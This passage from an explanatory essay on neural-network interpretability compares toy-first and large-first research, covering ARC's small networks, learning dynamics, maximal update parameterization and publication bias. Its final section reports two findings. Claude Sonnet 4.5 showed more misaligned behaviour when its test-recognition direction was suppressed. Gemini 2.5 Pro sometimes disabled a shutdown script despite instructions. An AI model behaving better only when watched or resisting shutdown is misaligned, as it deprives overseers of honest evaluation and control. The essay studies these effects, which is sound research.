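The matrix turns *h*<sub>1</sub> into (−*x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>0</sub>), so the two entries of *h*<sub>2</sub> are *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub> and *x*<sub>0</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>, with the negative one replaced by zero. The last layer subtracts each entry from the other, giving logits of *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub> for the first position and *x*<sub>0</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub> for the second. For the list (3, 1), the logits are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position.

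The trained network's weights have the same signs but different sizes, and it makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 lists. ARC calculated this error rate from the weights alone. Measuring it by testing examples would have taken tens of thousands of lists. ARC uses this comparison as its practical test of an explanation, which should estimate the network's accuracy at least as well as random examples do for the same amount of computation.

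The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It has not yet managed to understand a network with 432 parameters, which handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons calculate, but most of the others have too many strong connections for the same approach to work. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), Hilton still described networks of this size as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

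Language models can easily do these tasks, so ARC argues that nobody will fully understand a language model until they can fully understand networks like these. But the same result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to work up from tiny networks to ones with billions of parameters. Even the best explanations of large models cover only one behaviour and leave part of it unexplained.

*Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes a different way to build up, by training networks so that simple behaviours depend on small, separate circuits. OpenAI, which published it, calls this a "very ambitious bet" and expects a long path to its most powerful models. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by one of the researchers involved, compares the results so far with earlier work. In 2022, the circuit researchers found for a simple behaviour had more than two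 dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The new method explains behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The essay acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the new circuits come from models trained to be interpretable. The researcher hopes that a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach the field how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

### Knowing what to look for

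A researcher can record every number in a large model and still miss an effect, because people plot only the quantities they have some reason to think matter. *Physics of AI – How to Begin* (2026), also by Liu, describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem in which researchers need to know what to measure before they can see an effect, but need to see effects before they know what to measure. Researchers can start with toy models, where trying many measurements takes little effort. People reproducing grokking, for example, noticed sudden spikes in the loss, which then became a research subject of their own. Researchers recognized the circular representation of numbers in language models partly because they had already seen it in small networks.

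Liu therefore wants to catalogue how simple networks behave on simple data first, much as physicists study particles before their interactions. The second stage would combine the same parts into complex networks, still with simple data, and the third would move to real data. Liu expects the second stage to be almost trivial after the first. This seems optimistic, since ARC explained one network almost completely but a larger one of the same kind only very partially.

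The argument also applies better to some effects than to others. Engineers discovered attention sinks and outlier features without any toy model, when ordinary methods of saving memory failed. People notice an effect that breaks something, even if they have no name for it. Experience with toy models is more useful for noticing effects that cause no visible trouble, such as how a model represents numbers.

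Simon and colleagues value simplified models that mathematicians can solve, because the solutions suggest what to look for in realistic networks. One example is the order in which a deep linear network learns. In the simplest case, the network multiplies its input by two weights in succession and has to learn to multiply it by *s*. If the weights start out equal, their product *u* changes with training time *t* as:

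$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-u)$$

Growth is slow at first because *u* is small, then speeds up, and stops when *u* reaches *s*. Suppose a network has to learn two separate relationships, with *s* = 4 and *s* = 1, and both products start at 0.01. By time 1.2, the network has learned 97% of the stronger relationship but only 10% of the weaker one. Under suitable assumptions, larger deep linear networks split into independent parts that behave like this, so they learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Many non-linear networks also learn simple functions before complex ones.

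Theory of this kind has also produced a tool for training large models. The usual way of setting up a network means that the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider. Theorists studied networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer and asked how each setting should change with width for learning to remain well behaved. Their answer, the *maximal update parameterization*, separates the learning rate *η* into a constant and a factor that depends on the width *n*:

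$$\eta=\eta_0\,n^{c}$$

The theory supplies the exponent *c*, so experimenters only have to find *η*<sub>0</sub>. If *c* is −1, for example, a layer 16 times as wide needs one-sixteenth the learning rate. In 2022, Yang and colleagues used this approach to tune hyperparameters in small models and transfer them to much larger ones, where they remained close to optimal. The mathematics describes the limit of infinite width and does not fully explain why the rule works so well at ordinary widths.

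This success came slowly. Researchers had studied infinitely wide networks since at least 1996, but at first only before training. Around 2018, they worked out how such networks learn under the standard scaling, and found that the hidden representations hardly change during training. Real networks do change their representations, so the simplified version lacked one of the most important features of learning, and it would have been reasonable at the time to call the approach a dead end.

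### Which explanations are worth having

Simon and colleagues describe a recent split among interpretability researchers. An ambitious camp wants a complete explanatory theory, while a pragmatic camp mostly wants interventions that solve particular problems. Pragmatists recommend choosing a measurable task that stands in for an important goal, trying the simplest methods first, and checking after a few weeks whether open-ended exploration has led to anything useful. They prefer to work on current large models, because the quirks of toy models and very small language models may not generalize. They accept that research with no application in mind may lead to major discoveries, but they think researchers already do more than enough of it because many of them enjoy it.

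*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replies that a remedy nobody understands may stop working without warning, especially when a new kind of model replaces the current one. A commenter on the essay objects that complete understanding is unattainable, since a person cannot hold all the detail in a large model. The commenter sees little difference between the ambitious and pragmatic approaches if the goal is only a better partial understanding. Another commenter thinks the ambitious approach has a reasonable chance of working in time, partly because AI might automate much of the research.

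Jeffares and van der Schaar care more about how broadly an explanation applies than about the size of the model. To show how easily an effect can be "explained", they counted the prime numbers among a network's rounded parameters. The count tracked test performance in examples of both double descent and grokking, without using the test answers. The pattern is real, but nobody could improve a network by controlling how many of its parameters are prime, so they would rather use odd effects to test general theories.

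One objection is that nobody can predict which theories will prove useful. One reply is that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one. The history of infinitely wide networks suggests that such estimates can be badly wrong for years, although it is only one case.

Their advice applies to large-first research too. An account of one attention head in one model may be correct and interest that model's users, but not help explain the next model. Even Liu does not recommend toy models for every problem. In *When should I use physics of AI?* (2026), Liu advises starting with a good problem and using whatever method works, even if that only means tuning hyperparameters, and warns that a method becomes a doctrine when researchers treat it as the only acceptable one.

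### Missing failures in the published record

The well-known successes are poor evidence of how often each direction works, although they seem to favour large-first research. Nobody seems to have systematically counted how many effects researchers have tried to carry over in either direction and how many attempts succeeded. Jeffares and van der Schaar come closest, but their figures measure how much attention the effects received. By June 2025, the original papers on double descent, grokking and lottery tickets had 7,272 citations between them, and 389 papers accepted at three major conferences in 2024 mentioned at least one of the three effects. These figures do not measure how many of those papers found anything in a large model.

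Unpublished failures could easily distort the comparison. A team that sees an effect in a large model and cannot reproduce it in a small one has little to publish. A team that finds a striking toy effect can publish it whether or not it ever appears in a large model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers attempt 100 projects in each direction and 10 succeed in each. They publish all the successes, a tenth of the failed large-first projects and half of the failed toy-first ones:

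| | Large-first | Toy-first |
|---|---|---|
| Successes published | 10 | 10 |
| Failures published | 9 | 45 |
| Apparent success rate | 53% | 18% |
| True success rate | 10% | 10% |

Large-first research would appear three times as successful even though both directions worked equally often. The bias could also run the other way, because many toy results never become papers. According to Liu, a paper about an effect needs either a demonstration across many settings or a real surprise. Liu admits to casually discarding fascinating effects that fit neither pattern. Some of these might have had counterparts in large models, and presumably nobody has looked for them.

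Researchers could also disagree about how to classify the successes. The work on induction heads and on superposition combined questions about large models with discoveries in very small ones. Counting both as toy-first research would produce a very different tally from counting both as large-first. The date of the count matters too, since infinitely wide networks would have counted as a failure in 2018 and a success a few years later.

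A fair comparison would have to include failed projects as well as successful ones. Researchers would register each attempt before they knew the result, record where they first saw the effect, and report whether they found it in the other kind of model. Jeffares and van der Schaar already recommend preregistration and the publication of negative results for research on odd effects. Until someone makes this comparison, the successes are good evidence that starting from large models can produce tested explanations and useful remedies, but not that it does so more often than starting from small ones for the same effort.

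### Effects that resist reduction

Large-first research is also limited because a small model cannot show an effect that depends on an ability it lacks. For example, some large models recognize when they are being tested and behave better as a result, which is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic's standard tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, but the rate of such behaviour rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests from the model's hidden state. A model too small to tell a test from ordinary use cannot behave differently in the two situations, so it cannot be used to study this effect. The same problem would arise with a model that hides its goals or plans several steps ahead to deceive its users.

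Other effects may need scale for less obvious reasons. Simon and colleagues give the example of vision and language models, whose internal representations become more alike as the models get larger and better. Researchers noticed this trend only after several years of growth in model size. A small model could show the weak similarity at the start of the trend, but not how the trend continues in larger models. More recent work has found that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Broad misalignment from training on insecure code may also need a large model.

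When the model cannot be smaller, researchers can sometimes simplify the situation instead. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a series of mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, one to finish the problems and one to accept the shutdown. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This was also an ablation, but the researchers changed a sentence in the prompt and did not need a small model.
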